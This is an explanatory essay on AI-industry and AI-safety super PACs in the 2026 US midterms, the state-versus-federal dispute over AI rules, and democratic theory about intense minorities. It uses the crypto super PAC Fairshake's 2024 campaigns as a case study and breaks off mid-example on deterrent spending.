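# AI industry super PACs and the democratic objection to intense minorities

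## What are super PACs, intense minorities and the dispute over AI rules?

The artificial intelligence (AI) industry became a large spender in US elections during the 2026 midterm campaign. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political committee that backs candidates who favor light regulation and a single set of national rules for AI. A rival network, Public First, followed months later and backs those who favor stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries alone. Both work largely through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Their contest bears on an old question in democratic theory about how much say a small group should have when its members care about an issue far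 more than most people do.

### How unlimited spending became legal

US law caps what a person may give to a candidate for federal office, currently at $3,500 per election, and bars corporations from giving to candidates at all. The usual justification is that these limits prevent corruption, since a large gift can buy a favor. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted that justification for limits on gifts to candidates but not for overall limits on spending, where it saw less danger of a bargain between spender and candidate.

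Two court decisions in 2010 took the distinction much further. The first began with Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation that wanted to pay cable companies to offer viewers a film about Hillary Clinton shortly before the 2008 presidential primaries. Federal law prohibited corporations from funding such material. In January 2010 the Supreme Court struck the prohibition down and allowed corporations to make independent expenditures, meaning payments for messages that openly urge voters to elect or defeat a named candidate, without coordination with any candidate. The Court's reasoning, in the FEC (2010) summary of *Citizens United*, was that independent spending does not give rise to corruption or to the appearance of it. (The FEC is the Federal Election Commission, the agency that administers federal campaign finance law.)

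In an earlier case, *Austin*, the Court had let a state restrict corporate election spending because corporate wealth may have "little or no correlation to the public's support" for the corporation's ideas. *Citizens United* also overruled *Austin*, on the ground that the government may not limit political speech because of the speaker's wealth. American courts therefore do not consider whether a spender's budget matches the number of people who agree with the spender. Someone who thinks a mismatch is undemocratic has to make the case as political theory or as a proposal to change the law.

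After *Citizens United*, political committees still could not accept more than $5,000 a year from any one person. In March 2010, a federal appeals court removed that cap for committees that make only independent expenditures, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. Building on *Citizens United*, the court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can contributions to a group that does nothing else (FEC, 2010). That July, the FEC told two organizations, the Club for Growth and Commonsense Ten, that they could set up such committees, which journalists soon named super PACs. In the 2024 election cycle, super PACs and other independent groups spent more than $4 billion, according to *A Better Balance for Campaign Finance Disclosure* (Vandewalker, 2026), a policy brief from the Brennan Center for Justice, which favors tighter rules.

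Super PACs are less separate from candidates than the word "independent" may suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains that the two are not allowed to discuss certain strategic information or the timing of an ad, and that deciding whether they have done so can be highly complex. A candidate may also ask donors to give to a super PAC, up to $5,000 for an individual. Defenders see super PACs as an outlet for free speech, while opponents see them as a way around the limits on contributions to candidates.

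### Nonprofits that need not name their donors

A super PAC must disclose its donors. Many political operations, including both AI networks, pair their super PACs with a nonprofit that generally does not have to disclose its own. The nonprofit is usually a 501(c)(4), named for a section of the tax code.

| Type of group | May it give to federal candidates? | Most that one person may give it | Does the public learn who its donors are? |
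|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional PAC | Yes, up to $5,000 per election | $5,000 a year | Yes, above $200 |
| Super PAC | No | No limit | Yes, above $200 |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | No | No limit | Usually not |

Such a nonprofit can run "issue ads" that praise or attack a candidate by name. If the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the nonprofit generally has to make public only an annual tax filing with the total it raised, according to the Washington news outlet NOTUS (2026). In 2002 Congress tightened the disclosure rules for ads that mention candidates shortly before an election, but only on television, radio and similar media. Vandewalker points out that the rule doesn't cover the internet, where much campaigning now happens.

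A nonprofit can also pass money on to a super PAC. The super PAC then lists the nonprofit as its donor, and the person or company that originally gave the money remains undisclosed. Both parties do this routinely. Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026) examined the four main super PACs that work to elect Democrats and Republicans to Congress. Between January 2025 and June 2026 they raised $714.6 million, including $197.7 million from their own affiliated nonprofits.

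Build American AI is the nonprofit on the industry side, and Public First Action is the one on the safety side. The public knows that the AI company Anthropic committed $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 because Anthropic announced it. Anthropic also stipulated that the money could not go to elections, but outsiders would have trouble checking this from public records.

### What the filings leave out

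Anyone can look up a super PAC's donors on the FEC's website. The committee must report its spending and the name, address, occupation and employer of each person who gives more than $200 in an election cycle. Most of what journalists and researchers know about AI money in the 2026 elections comes from these records, which are good evidence of how much a named donor gave to a committee and when, but don't include the donor's reasons.

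Totals for a whole network are harder to establish. Leading the Future said it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the main super PAC's own filing for the year, which NOTUS reviewed, showed $50.3 million. Two affiliated super PACs reported well under $1 million more from outside donors. The filings do not account for the rest, which may have gone to nonprofits or been promised but not yet paid.

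The spending record also has gaps. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a group that advocates stricter campaign finance rules, filed an FEC complaint against American Mission and Think Big, two super PACs in the Leading the Future network. It alleges that each sent more than 90% of its spending, over $10 million in total, to two Delaware corporations that list mail centers as their addresses. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that the two corporations were formed on the same day in 2025. If the allegation is right, the filings conceal which firms made the ads and sent the messages. The FEC has been unable to rule on the complaint.

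The FEC needs four commissioners to approve an enforcement action and has had only two. It lost its quorum in the spring of 2025. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit for bringing a case. On December 1, 2026, a Senate committee advanced two nominees who would restore the quorum. The agency has kept accepting and publishing reports, so disclosure largely worked during the 2026 elections even though enforcement was largely suspended. This applied equally to both AI networks.

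### The dispute over state and federal rules

The two networks disagree about who should write the rules for companies that develop AI, and how strict those rules should be. Congress has passed no general AI safety law. Some states have passed their own laws, aimed mainly at developers of "frontier" models, the most capable ones. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. California has a comparable law, and the Illinois legislature passed a frontier safety bill in 2026.

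A federal statute can override state laws on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption. Two attempts to limit state AI laws failed in Congress in 2025. In November 2025 President Trump called for one federal standard in place of fifty state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*), and in December he ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 the White House released a legislative framework and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement. None of these is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency has the power to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

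How much state law a federal law would override depends on its wording. It can set a ceiling, which bars states from going beyond the federal rule or from regulating the matter at all. A bipartisan draft of June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was closer to a ceiling. It would have set federal requirements on transparency and incident reporting and restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). A federal law can instead set a floor, which leaves more protective state laws in force and overrides weaker ones. Trahan was calling for a floor by November.

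Leading the Future and its allies argue that a patchwork of state rules would slow American innovation and help China overtake the United States in AI. They want Congress to set a single set of standards and safeguards for the whole country.

Public First and its allies oppose overriding state AI laws before Congress passes strong federal rules. They argue that the states have supplied most of the existing binding safeguards, and that without those laws developers would be nearly unregulated.

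Neither camp opposes a federal law in itself, but they disagree over how much it should demand of developers and whether states should lose their power to act before that is settled. The industry says it wants a "national regulatory framework," which NOTUS describes as a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their AI laws. Whether that is fair depends on what safeguards the industry would accept in exchange.

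### Intensity and numbers

Suppose a town council proposes to close the public swimming pool, which would save each household a few dollars a year. Of the town's 10,000 adults, 6,000 would mildly prefer the savings. Three hundred swim there most mornings and badly want the pool to stay open, and the rest have no opinion. The swimmers spend their evenings at council meetings and say they will vote against any councillor who supports closure. The 6,000 don't attend the meetings, and at the next election they vote based on candidates' views on schools and roads.

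Political scientists would say the swimmers' preference has greater *intensity*, which is how much a person cares which side of an issue wins, shown by what they will give up for it. The pool also has greater *salience* for the swimmers, meaning that it counts for more, relative to other issues, in their vote than in their neighbors' votes. The swimmers are an *intense minority*, a minority whose members care far more about an issue than most people do. The 6,000 are a *diffuse majority*, the larger public that may hold a view but seldom votes, donates or organizes because of it. A councillor who votes for closure stands to lose nearly 300 votes and gain almost none, so the pool may well stay open even though its opponents outnumber its supporters twenty to one.

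A property developer who hopes to buy the land might also pay for leaflets supporting closure. The developer has more at stake than almost anyone in town and spends accordingly, though it may hope to get the money back. It is on the same side as the 6,000, but for its own reasons. A small group with a great deal at stake can side with the wider public or against it, and we can't tell which from how hard it fights.

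In the AI dispute, the safety advocates are researchers, nonprofit staff, donors and volunteers who believe advanced AI could cause severe, perhaps catastrophic, harm and want binding rules for its developers. The industry donors are executives, investors and companies with money in AI. The largest backers of Leading the Future include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The two groups overlap because Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI, funds the safety side, as do some of its staff. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats the donors on both sides as one "incredibly small" group that has given more than $180 million.

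The wider public's position is less clear. The same report cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed the construction of AI data centers in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and quality of life. The poll shows a majority view on one AI issue, but not on incident reports or preemption, and it does not show how many people would change their vote over data centers.

Critics say that mobilized concern gives the safety advocates more influence than their numbers justify, but no democratic mandate. The 6,000 residents might recognize this complaint. But the people paying to defeat the advocates' candidates are also few and also have a great deal at stake. If both sides are small groups that care intensely, does the complaint against one of them still hold?

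## What is the democratic objection to intense minorities?

The 6,000 residents' complaint against the swimmers has a general form, and political theorists have argued about it since at least the 1950s. Applied to AI policy, it has four premises:

1. Every citizen has a claim to an equal say over what the government does.
2. A small group whose members care intensely about an issue gets more than an equal say on it.
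3. Caring intensely does not make a view right, and it does not authorize anyone to act on that view for everyone else.
4. AI safety advocates are such a group.

The democratic objection is that all four claims are true, so the advocates have more influence over AI policy than their numbers justify, and their concern gives them no democratic mandate.

### What each premise needs

The first premise states a common ideal. In *Polyarchy* (1971), the political scientist Robert Dahl lists equal weight for citizens' preferences among the requirements of democracy. Kenneth May made this ideal precise for votes between two options in 1952, when he proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets a certain set of conditions. *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017) sets out these conditions. Swapping the names of two voters must not change the result, and the rule must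 treat the two options alike. If an option is ahead or tied and a voter moves toward it, that option must win. The rule must also accept any combination of opinions and always produce a winner or a tie.

The proof is short. When equal numbers favor each option, the result must be a tie, because a rule that picked one would treat the two differently. One more supporter on either side then breaks the tie.

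May's theorem also has the condition that each ballot records only which option a voter prefers, or that the voter is indifferent. Because this condition excludes intensity from the start, the theorem cannot show that intensity ought not to count. May granted in a footnote that readers might question how realistic the condition is.

Whether the second premise is true depends on what "say" means. The swimmers have the same vote and the same right to attend council meetings and speak as everyone else in town, so they have more than an equal say only if "say" means influence over the result. The first premise must then use "say" in the same sense, which makes it harder to defend. In any free society, people who spend their evenings on an issue will tend to influence it more than people who stay at home.

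The third premise contains a claim about truth and a claim about authority. The claim about truth is that passionate people can be mistaken, whether they number 300 or 6,000. On authority, Jeremy Waldron's *Five to Four* asks whether majorities should decide because they tend to find the right answer or because the procedure is fair. If the reason is fairness, a majority may act even when it is wrong, and an intense minority that is right has no authority to overrule it. This premise would hold even if safety advocates were correct about the dangers of advanced AI.

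The fourth premise is factual, and it conflates the size of a group with the popularity of its view. Few people work, donate or volunteer for AI safety, but the majority could still agree with them, as it did with the property developer. Only evidence about public opinion can settle whether it does, and the answer may differ between AI issues.

### Three versions of the objection

People who make the objection may have any of three complaints in mind. The *mandate version* is that intensity does not give a group a mandate. If the leader of the swimmers tells the council that the town has spoken, a resident might answer that 300 people are not the town. The *fairness version* is that unequal influence is unfair, whatever the council decides. Even if the swimmers claim no mandate, a resident might resent their getting private meetings with councillors that other residents could not get. The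 *distortion version* is that policy strays from what most people want. A resident with this complaint minds only that the pool stays open when 6,000 people would rather have the savings.

Either complaint can hold without the other. If most residents had wanted to keep the pool, the private meetings would still have been unfair but would not have distorted policy. And if the swimmers had done nothing but vote based on the pool, while everyone else voted based on schools and roads, policy could have strayed from the majority's preference even though all residents had the same chance to shape it.

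The mandate version of the objection is the hardest to rebut, but it has little force against ordinary advocacy. Citizens do not need a mandate to write to a councillor or campaign for a candidate. They need one only if they claim to speak for the public. Even election winners have trouble establishing a mandate. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, remark that Dahl was well aware how difficult it is to get a "mandate" out of an electorate, since people vote for a candidate for many reasons at once.

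### Dahl and the majority that barely cares

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory, Expanded Edition*, a reissue of a 1956 book, Dahl (2013) describes American constitutional thought as a compromise between the political equality of all adults and the desire to limit what majorities can do. James Madison and his allies feared tyranny, which Dahl defines on their behalf as any severe deprivation of a natural right. A minority can be tyrannical under that definition just as a majority can, but Dahl found that the founders worried much more about majorities.

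Early in the book, Dahl imagines a bare majority that slightly prefers one policy and an almost equally large minority that very strongly prefers another. In a passage that Kendall and Carey quote, Dahl writes that a person who accepts majority rule when both sides care about equally might find it "intolerable" in this case, and that probably no one would want it in every situation. Dahl returns to the case in Chapter 4, "Equality, Diversity, and Intensity," and suggests that if anything today corresponds to the tyranny Madison feared, it is an apathetic majority forcing its policy on an intense minority.

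Henry Mayo, a political theorist whom Kendall and Carey also quote, considered the same case in 1960. He conceded that, in such artificial terms, letting a bare, lukewarm majority overrule a passionate minority would offend common sense and fair play. But he thought the case would not arise, except possibly with alienated or permanent minorities.

Dahl also had to explain how anyone could compare the strength of two people's feelings. He proposed ranking intensity by something observable, such as what people say about their feelings, on the assumption that human beings are enough alike for the comparison to mean something. Douglas Morgan of Northwestern University, an early critic, found Dahl's perplexity about judging intensity "peculiar" and complained that Dahl refused to wrestle with the ethical issues. The second complaint is directly relevant to the objection because Dahl shows that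 majority rule can look intolerable to someone who otherwise accepts it, but not that the minority has a right to win.

Dahl doubted that any constitution could solve the problem. Student notes on the book, archived as Wikisum's *Dahl*, give his conclusion as "No solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules." According to the notes, Dahl considered and rejected two features of the US system that people often credit with protecting intense minorities: the Supreme Court's power to strike down laws and the equal representation of states in the Senate.

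Such devices fail because constitutional rules respond to numbers, places and legal rights, none of which reliably tracks how much people care. A two-thirds rule would help 40 people who care intensely against 60 who barely care, but it would help 40 people who barely care against an intense 60 just as much. The Senate gives extra weight to people in small states, however strongly they feel, and does nothing for an intense minority spread evenly across the country.

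In Dahl's view, a broad agreement on values among citizens and politicians protects minorities by removing the most oppressive options before anyone votes on them. He thought democratic decision-making could not cope when that agreement was missing and two large groups held strong opposing beliefs, as before the American Civil War.

Balinski and Laraki think a voting rule can do more than Dahl allowed. Under their method, *majority judgment*, each voter grades every option on a fixed scale, and the option with the higher middle grade wins. Here is an invented example with five voters:

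| Voter | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very good | Good |
| 2 | Good | Fair |
| 3 | Fair | Poor |
| 4 | Poor | Excellent |
| 5 | Poor | Excellent |

Three of the five prefer A, each by a single grade, so A wins under majority rule. But B wins under majority judgment because its median grade is Good and A's is Fair. The intense side does not always win under majority judgment. If the first three voters had all graded A Good and B Fair, A would have had the higher median and won.

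*Voting Squared* starts from a similar problem, a town where a bare majority with no strong views blocks a park that would greatly benefit a large minority. Its remedy is quadratic voting, in which people can buy extra votes on an issue at a price equal to the square of the number they buy. Two votes cost four units and three cost nine, so people have reason to buy many votes only on issues that matter a lot to them.

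Under majority judgment, voters grade candidates on the same scale, which lets them register strong feelings without spending time or money. This suggests that counting intensity is compatible with treating voters equally. But ordinary American ballots don't record intensity. People instead convey it to politicians by organizing, lobbying and donating, and they differ greatly in their means to do so.

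### A dinner party and a jury

Kendall and Carey begin with two couples deciding whether to play bridge, go to a movie, listen to chamber music or chat after dinner. Mr. and Mrs. Jones and Mrs. Smith each have a mild preference. Mr. Smith is tired, has listened to chamber music all afternoon and could not face a movie or bridge. If the group does anything except chat, he will go along grudgingly. Kendall and Carey observe that some theorists find this an easy case and say Mr. Smith should have his way, because that is fairer to him and less likely to cause a quarrel.

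Kendall and Carey agree that a group should pay attention to people like Mr. Smith. In their view, a system that ignores intensity is unstable and defeats its own purposes, because it fails to win the cooperation it needs from the people it overrules. But they explicitly dissociate themselves from the idea that intense preferences should get a "green light" merely because they are intense. The others should take Mr. Smith's tiredness into account, but it does not entitle him to decide.

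They argue that a well-built political system can help each side anticipate how the others will react. They write that the American system probably earns an "A+" by this standard for its performance before the Civil War, because John C. Calhoun's last speech to the Senate, in 1850, showed that politicians could see the danger coming. A system can evidently meet this standard and still fail to prevent a war.

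Surveys of the time found that most Americans neither knew nor cared about the major issues of public policy. Kendall and Carey therefore describe ordinary politics as a contest in which those who want a change and those who resist it plead their cases before a "jury" of people whom the issue does not involve or affect. Intensity gets a side a hearing, but the jury, which has no strong feelings on the issue, decides the outcome.

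If politics works this way, the mandate version of the objection is right, since neither side gains a mandate from its passion. The fairness version is weaker, because the intense group gets only a hearing and the jury still decides. That depends on whether both sides can reach the jury, which is one of the things the two AI networks are contesting. It also depends on whether the jurors listen, and the surveys that led Kendall and Carey to the jury image give reason to doubt that they do. The 6,000 were not paying attention, and the swimmers won without persuading any of them.

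### When a candidate sides with the minority

Balinski and Laraki criticize Dahl for never mentioning the relative sizes of the majority and the minority, which matter to any candidate who wants to win.

Consider a simplified example with 100 voters and a candidate who cares only about votes and knows how everyone feels. It leaves out turnout, donations and every other reason for liking a candidate. Sixty voters mildly favor policy A, and 10% of them will choose a candidate based on this issue. Forty strongly favor policy B, and 30% of them will do so. Backing A yields 60 × 0.10 = 6 votes and backing B yields 40 × 0.30 = 12, so the candidate backs B even though most voters prefer A.

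In general, such a candidate backs the minority when

minority's size × share of it that votes on the issue > majority's size × share of it that votes on the issue.

For the minority to win, the gap in salience has to be larger than the gap in numbers. In the example, members of the minority are three times as likely to vote on the issue, while the majority is only one and a half times as large. If 20% of the majority voted on the issue, A would also bring the candidate 12 votes, and the candidate would have no reason to prefer either policy. Above 20%, the majority would win.

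The condition is very hard for tiny groups to meet. Suppose only 2 of the 100 voters favor B, and both vote on the issue. If 3 of the other 98 also vote on it, they outweigh those 2. AI safety advocates are surely much less than 2% of the electorate, and so are the industry donors. Neither group can move many candidates with its own votes. Any influence they have comes mostly from persuading other people, supplying expertise or spending money.

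### Hill's model of costly signals

Seth Hill, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argues in *Frustrated Majorities* (2022) that politicians who represent their constituents well will sometimes go against the majority, because they can be more certain of winning the votes of people who care intensely. Candidates seldom know how many people will base their vote on an issue, and Hill builds his theory of elections around this uncertainty. The opening chapter, *Majoritarian Politics and Minority Interests*, argues that special interests and the failures of voters do not fully explain why majorities lose. To isolate intensity, Hill excludes those other explanations from his model, as the chapter *Sketching a Theory of Intensity and Electoral Competition* explains, by assuming that nobody bribes anyone and that candidates have no policy preferences of their own.

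The mathematics is in a companion article, *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (2022). In its model, two candidates compete for three voters. Everyone knows that Voters 1 and 2 want one policy and that Voter 3 wants the other. Getting the preferred policy is worth 1 to a voter who cares mildly and some larger number, β, to a voter who cares intensely. Only the voters themselves know which kind they are, but everyone knows the probability, q, that any given voter is intense.

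Each voter may first take an action that takes time or money, such as volunteering, attending meetings or donating. The candidates observe these actions and announce their policies, and then the voters vote. The more intensely a voter cares about the policy, the more likely it is to decide that person's vote. Chance also affects each vote, to represent everything else that people weigh. Hill calculates the expected votes and shows that both candidates do best to side with Voter 3 when they believe that Voter 3's intensity is at least as great as the combined intensity of Voters 1 and 2. This amounts to a vote count in which each side's total is its size times its intensity.

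The actions have to be costly because a mild Voter 3 would gain by claiming to be intense. Candidates can trust a signal only if a mild voter would not find it worth sending. Suppose q is one quarter and β is 6. Voter 3 can win only if the other two voters are both mild, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. A mild Voter 3 values the policy at 1, so a bluff would bring an expected gain of at most 0.56, and an action that costs 0.56 is not worth taking. The same action brings an intense Voter 3 an expected 6 × 0.56, or about 3.4, which leaves 2.8 after the cost. Only an intense Voter 3 acts, so candidates can believe the signal. Voters 1 and 2 also act when they are intense, to avoid losing a policy they would otherwise have had.

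The model can also have a stable outcome in which only the minority ever acts, if intense voters are fairly rare (q below about 0.3). An observer would then see activists only on the minority's side, even if some of the majority cared just as much. In other stable outcomes, actions convey no information and candidates ignore them. Hill's model thus shows that a vote-seeking candidate can have good reason to side with an intense minority, but not how often this happens.

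In an electorate of millions, one person's volunteering hardly changes what a candidate believes, so each supporter has an incentive to leave the work to others. Hill preserves the result by assuming that candidates regard a group as intense only if every member acts. No real movement meets that standard, although politicians may well apply a looser one.

Actions that take time, money or effort can also have other causes. Political scientists usually explain them by duty, identity or personal satisfaction. Kendall and Carey imagine a man with a paycheck in his hand who wishes above everything to disappear and start again but goes home to his family out of duty, so his behavior is a poor guide to what he wants. Hill claims that signaling can explain the same behavior as duty or habit, so a candidate who sees 50 volunteers at a rally still has to guess why they came.

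### Whether the minority's win can be good for everyone together

Hill also compares elections with and without costly signals by adding up the gains and losses of all three voters. The majority always does worse when signaling is possible, because it sometimes loses the policy it wants and its intense members sometimes send costly signals to defend it. The total across all three voters can still be higher with signaling than without it.

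In the same example with q at one quarter, the minority wins when Voter 3 is intense and the other two are mild, which happens about 14% of the time. Voter 3 then gains β while the others lose 1 each, a net gain of β − 2. With β at 6, the net gain is 4, or 0.56 on average given the 14% chance. But intense voters bear the cost of signaling whether they win or lose. Each of the three voters has a one-in-four chance of bearing a cost of 0.56, for an average total of 0.42. The electorate therefore gains 0.14 on average. If β were 4, the average gain before signaling costs would be only 0.28, and the electorate would be worse off. The gain equals the cost when β is 5, which is the threshold in Hill's proof. Signaling raises total welfare only if intense voters care more than five times as much as mild ones.

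This partly answers the distortion version of the objection, because a policy that departs from what most people want may still do more good than harm overall if the minority has enough at stake. But the answer relies on adding up gains and losses across different people, which many people reject, and on how much more strongly the minority cares than the majority, which nobody has measured for AI policy. It does not answer the mandate version, because people do not gain authority by benefiting society as a whole.

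Hill argues that the model does not favor the rich, because a signal's strength depends on how much of a sacrifice it is for the person sending it. A $1,000 donation means much less to a billionaire than to someone living paycheck to paycheck, so rich people would have to give far more to show the same intensity. This assumes that candidates discount large gifts according to the donor's wealth, and whether political money can be a valid signal at all is open to dispute. In the model, people's sacrifices inform candidates without changing who wins, whereas super PACs spend money to change who wins.

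### What the critics said

Three political scientists who reviewed *Frustrated Majorities* found the model well constructed but doubted that it fits real campaigns. In the model, candidates know what voters want but not how much they care. The reviewers suggested that the reverse may be closer to the truth. Emails, calls and donations make intensity fairly visible, while research shows that politicians often misjudge what their constituents want, perhaps because they infer it from those same messages. A candidate who hears mainly from one side may then conclude that most voters agree with it. Majorities would still lose to intense minorities, but because candidates misread what voters want, and Hill's more reassuring conclusions about democracy would not follow.

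Hill replied that the central result does not depend on who knows what. Even a candidate who knew every voter's position and intensity would sometimes side with a sufficiently intense minority, as in the example with 60 and 40 voters. Hill is right that majorities can lose without any error by politicians, but this defends only part of the theory because it does not establish how many actual defeats come from error. Hill accepted that uncertainty about voters' positions deserves separate study, and added that the welfare argument would weaken if costly actions harmed other people, as when a protest turns violent.

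The reviewers also questioned how to measure intensity. Sending an email takes time and donating takes money, but it is unclear how to compare the two, or what to conclude about people who can spare neither. Unless researchers can measure intensity in advance, the theory may explain a majority's defeat only after the fact. The reviewers added that Hill blurs intensity and salience. Someone can feel strongly about abortion and still vote on the economy, and only feelings that affect votes matter to a candidate seeking them. People could likewise feel strongly about AI but vote on other issues.

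Another of their criticisms is that on some issues there is no majority opinion, or hardly any opinion at all, and that views may shift during a campaign. Hill's model and the distortion version of the objection both assume a known majority. If most voters have no settled view on incident reports or the preemption of state laws, there is no majority preference for policy to stray from. Someone who objects to the safety advocates' influence on those questions would have to rely on the mandate or fairness version, or show that a majority view exists.

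## How did the crypto industry's super PAC work?

In Hill's model, an intense minority wins by showing candidates how strongly an issue will affect its members' votes. A company can't vote, but it can spend money to influence how other people do. The cryptocurrency industry did this in 2024 through the super PAC Fairshake. According to the Campaign Legal Center, the AI donors are closely following Fairshake's approach.

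### A shared fund

The industry had urgent reasons to seek political influence. FTX, a large crypto exchange, had gone bankrupt in November 2022, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US investment markets, was suing crypto companies. Duhigg (2024), in *Silicon Valley, the New Lobbying Monster*, counts more than 80 such lawsuits under then-chair Gary Gensler. Duhigg traces the industry's response partly to Chris Lehane, a political strategist who joined an advisory board at the crypto exchange Coinbase in 2023. Lehane had earlier helped Airbnb defeat a San Francisco ballot measure on short-term rentals, advising the company that politicians care most about re-election and will give in to a company that can endanger it.

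Fairshake registered with the FEC in 2023. Most of its money came from Coinbase, the payments company Ripple, and Andreessen Horowitz, which later backed Leading the Future. In December 2023, before the 2024 primaries, Fairshake and two affiliated super PACs announced that they had raised $78 million, according to FactCheck.org's *Fairshake*. One affiliate, Defend American Jobs, supports Republicans, and the other, Protect Progress, supports Democrats.

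Fairshake says its purpose is to support candidates who want the United States to be the home of the next generation of the internet. In *Contributing to the Fairshake PAC*, a16z crypto, one of its main donors, said it wanted leaders who would balance innovation with consumer protection. It argued that the industry could counteract the lobbies of big banks and big technology companies only by showing that it was a force too.

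*Big Crypto, Big Spending* (2024), a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, describes Fairshake as an effort to elect friends of the industry and defeat its skeptics. By August 2024, crypto companies had given $119 million of the $248 million that corporations had spent on that year's elections. Fairshake had raised $202.9 million, and Public Citizen calculates that 53% of it came directly from corporations that stood to profit. The donors' point about banks has some merit, because banks lobby on many of the same laws, but it doesn't help consumers who want stricter rules for both banks and crypto companies.

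### Friends in both parties

The network spent about $139 million on the 2024 congressional elections, according to *Fairshake: Crypto Titans Use Old-School Dollars to Turn Tide in Congress*. Much of it helped candidates the industry liked. About $20 million supported two Democrats who won Senate seats, Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan, and the network also backed Republicans in other races. An industry with allies in both parties is less vulnerable when control of Congress changes.

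Fairshake says it chooses races solely by whether a candidate will help pass laws that favor the industry. But some insiders told Mueller (2025), in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, that Fairshake followed the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group, into races where the result already looked safe. In New York, for example, AIPAC's super PAC began spending against Representative Jamaal Bowman on May 13, 2024, and eventually spent $9.87 million. Fairshake joined a month later with $2.08 million, and Bowman lost.

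AIPAC or its employees spent money in 61 of Fairshake's 65 races, but this proves little because AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates and would have overlapped with almost any list of races. A Fairshake spokesperson called the insiders' account "all BS." If the account is even partly right, Fairshake's record of wins partly reflects its skill at picking likely winners, in addition to any effect its spending had.

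### Katie Porter in California

Katie Porter, a Democratic member of the House, ran for the US Senate in 2024. California puts candidates of all parties on one primary ballot, and the top two advance to November. About three weeks before the primary, Porter learned that Fairshake was buying advertising against her. It spent $10,044,813, according to Citation Needed's *California Senate election*, a page from technology writer Molly White's tracker. Porter had raised about $30 million for her entire campaign.

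Porter had taken few positions on crypto. Duhigg reports that a website aligned with Fairshake called her strongly opposed to it and cited her vote in a committee she did not sit on. Fairshake reportedly saw her as a future ally of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a leading critic of the industry. Its ads called Porter a fake, an actor and a hypocrite but did not mention crypto.

Porter finished third with 15.3% of the vote, behind Adam Schiff, a Democrat, with 31.6%, and Steve Garvey, a Republican, with 31.5% (California Secretary of State, *Statement of Vote Summary Pages*). Fairshake boasted that Porter's alliance with Warren had "ended her career in Congress," according to the Los Angeles Times' *How cryptocurrency executives helped decide the California Senate primary* (2024).

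Schiff's side had also worked to keep Porter out of the top two. His campaign and its allies spent more than $10 million on ads that appeared to attack Garvey but were meant to rally Republicans behind him, so that Schiff could avoid a costly November race against another Democrat (CalMatters, 2024). Porter was level with Garvey when the crypto money arrived (CoinDesk, 2024). Two campaigns of similar size were therefore hurting her chances at about the same time, and the result alone doesn't show how much effect each one had.

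The size of Porter's defeat also counts against Fairshake's boast. To reach the top two, she would have needed about 590,000 people, or about 8% of voters, to switch to her from one of the leaders. To be the sole cause of her loss, Fairshake's ads would have had to take that many votes from her in three weeks. The ads may well have reduced her support, but she would probably have lost without them, and she might still have lost to Schiff if she had reached the November election.

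### Sherrod Brown in Ohio

Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and a longtime skeptic of crypto, chaired the committee that handles banking law. In 2024 Defend American Jobs spent $40.13 million to help his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, who had founded a company that used the technology behind crypto to register car titles. Moreno won, and with 90.6% of the vote counted he led 50.56% to 46.06%, according to the Dayton Daily News' *Ohio U.S. Senate race*.

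Defend American Jobs immediately took credit for Brown's defeat, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), "Thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." Tim Scott, the Republican who succeeded Brown as committee chair, later said the industry had put Moreno in the Senate.

This claim is more plausible than the one about Porter. Fairshake's network spent four times as much in Ohio, and a little over 2% of voters could have reversed the result by switching sides. But Democrats had found it nearly impossible to win statewide in Ohio, according to ABC News' *Democrat Sherrod Brown says US Senate departure won't be the last Ohioans hear from him*. Parts of the state had moved toward Donald Trump over the previous eight years, and a Republican group ran ads attacking Brown over transgender athletes, according to Signal Cleveland. Nobody has shown how the race would have gone without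 the crypto money.

### How a few attacks can influence many lawmakers

According to people familiar with Fairshake whom Duhigg interviewed, its supporters cared little about Porter herself. They wanted to warn other politicians that the industry would go after anyone who opposed it. This is deterrent spending, and a lawmaker's response to it can be written as a comparison. Taking a position is worthwhile if

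gain from the position > added chance of an attack × damage from an attack.

Suppose 60 lawmakers would like stricter crypto rules. Speaking up for them would raise each lawmaker's chance of re-election by 1 percentage point, while an attack by the super PAC would lower it by 20 points. Each lawmaker will speak up only if doing so adds less than 5 percentage points to the chance of an attack, since 5% of 20 points is 1 point. Suppose also that the super PAC chooses its targets at random from those who speak up, and that everyone knows how many attacks it can afford.

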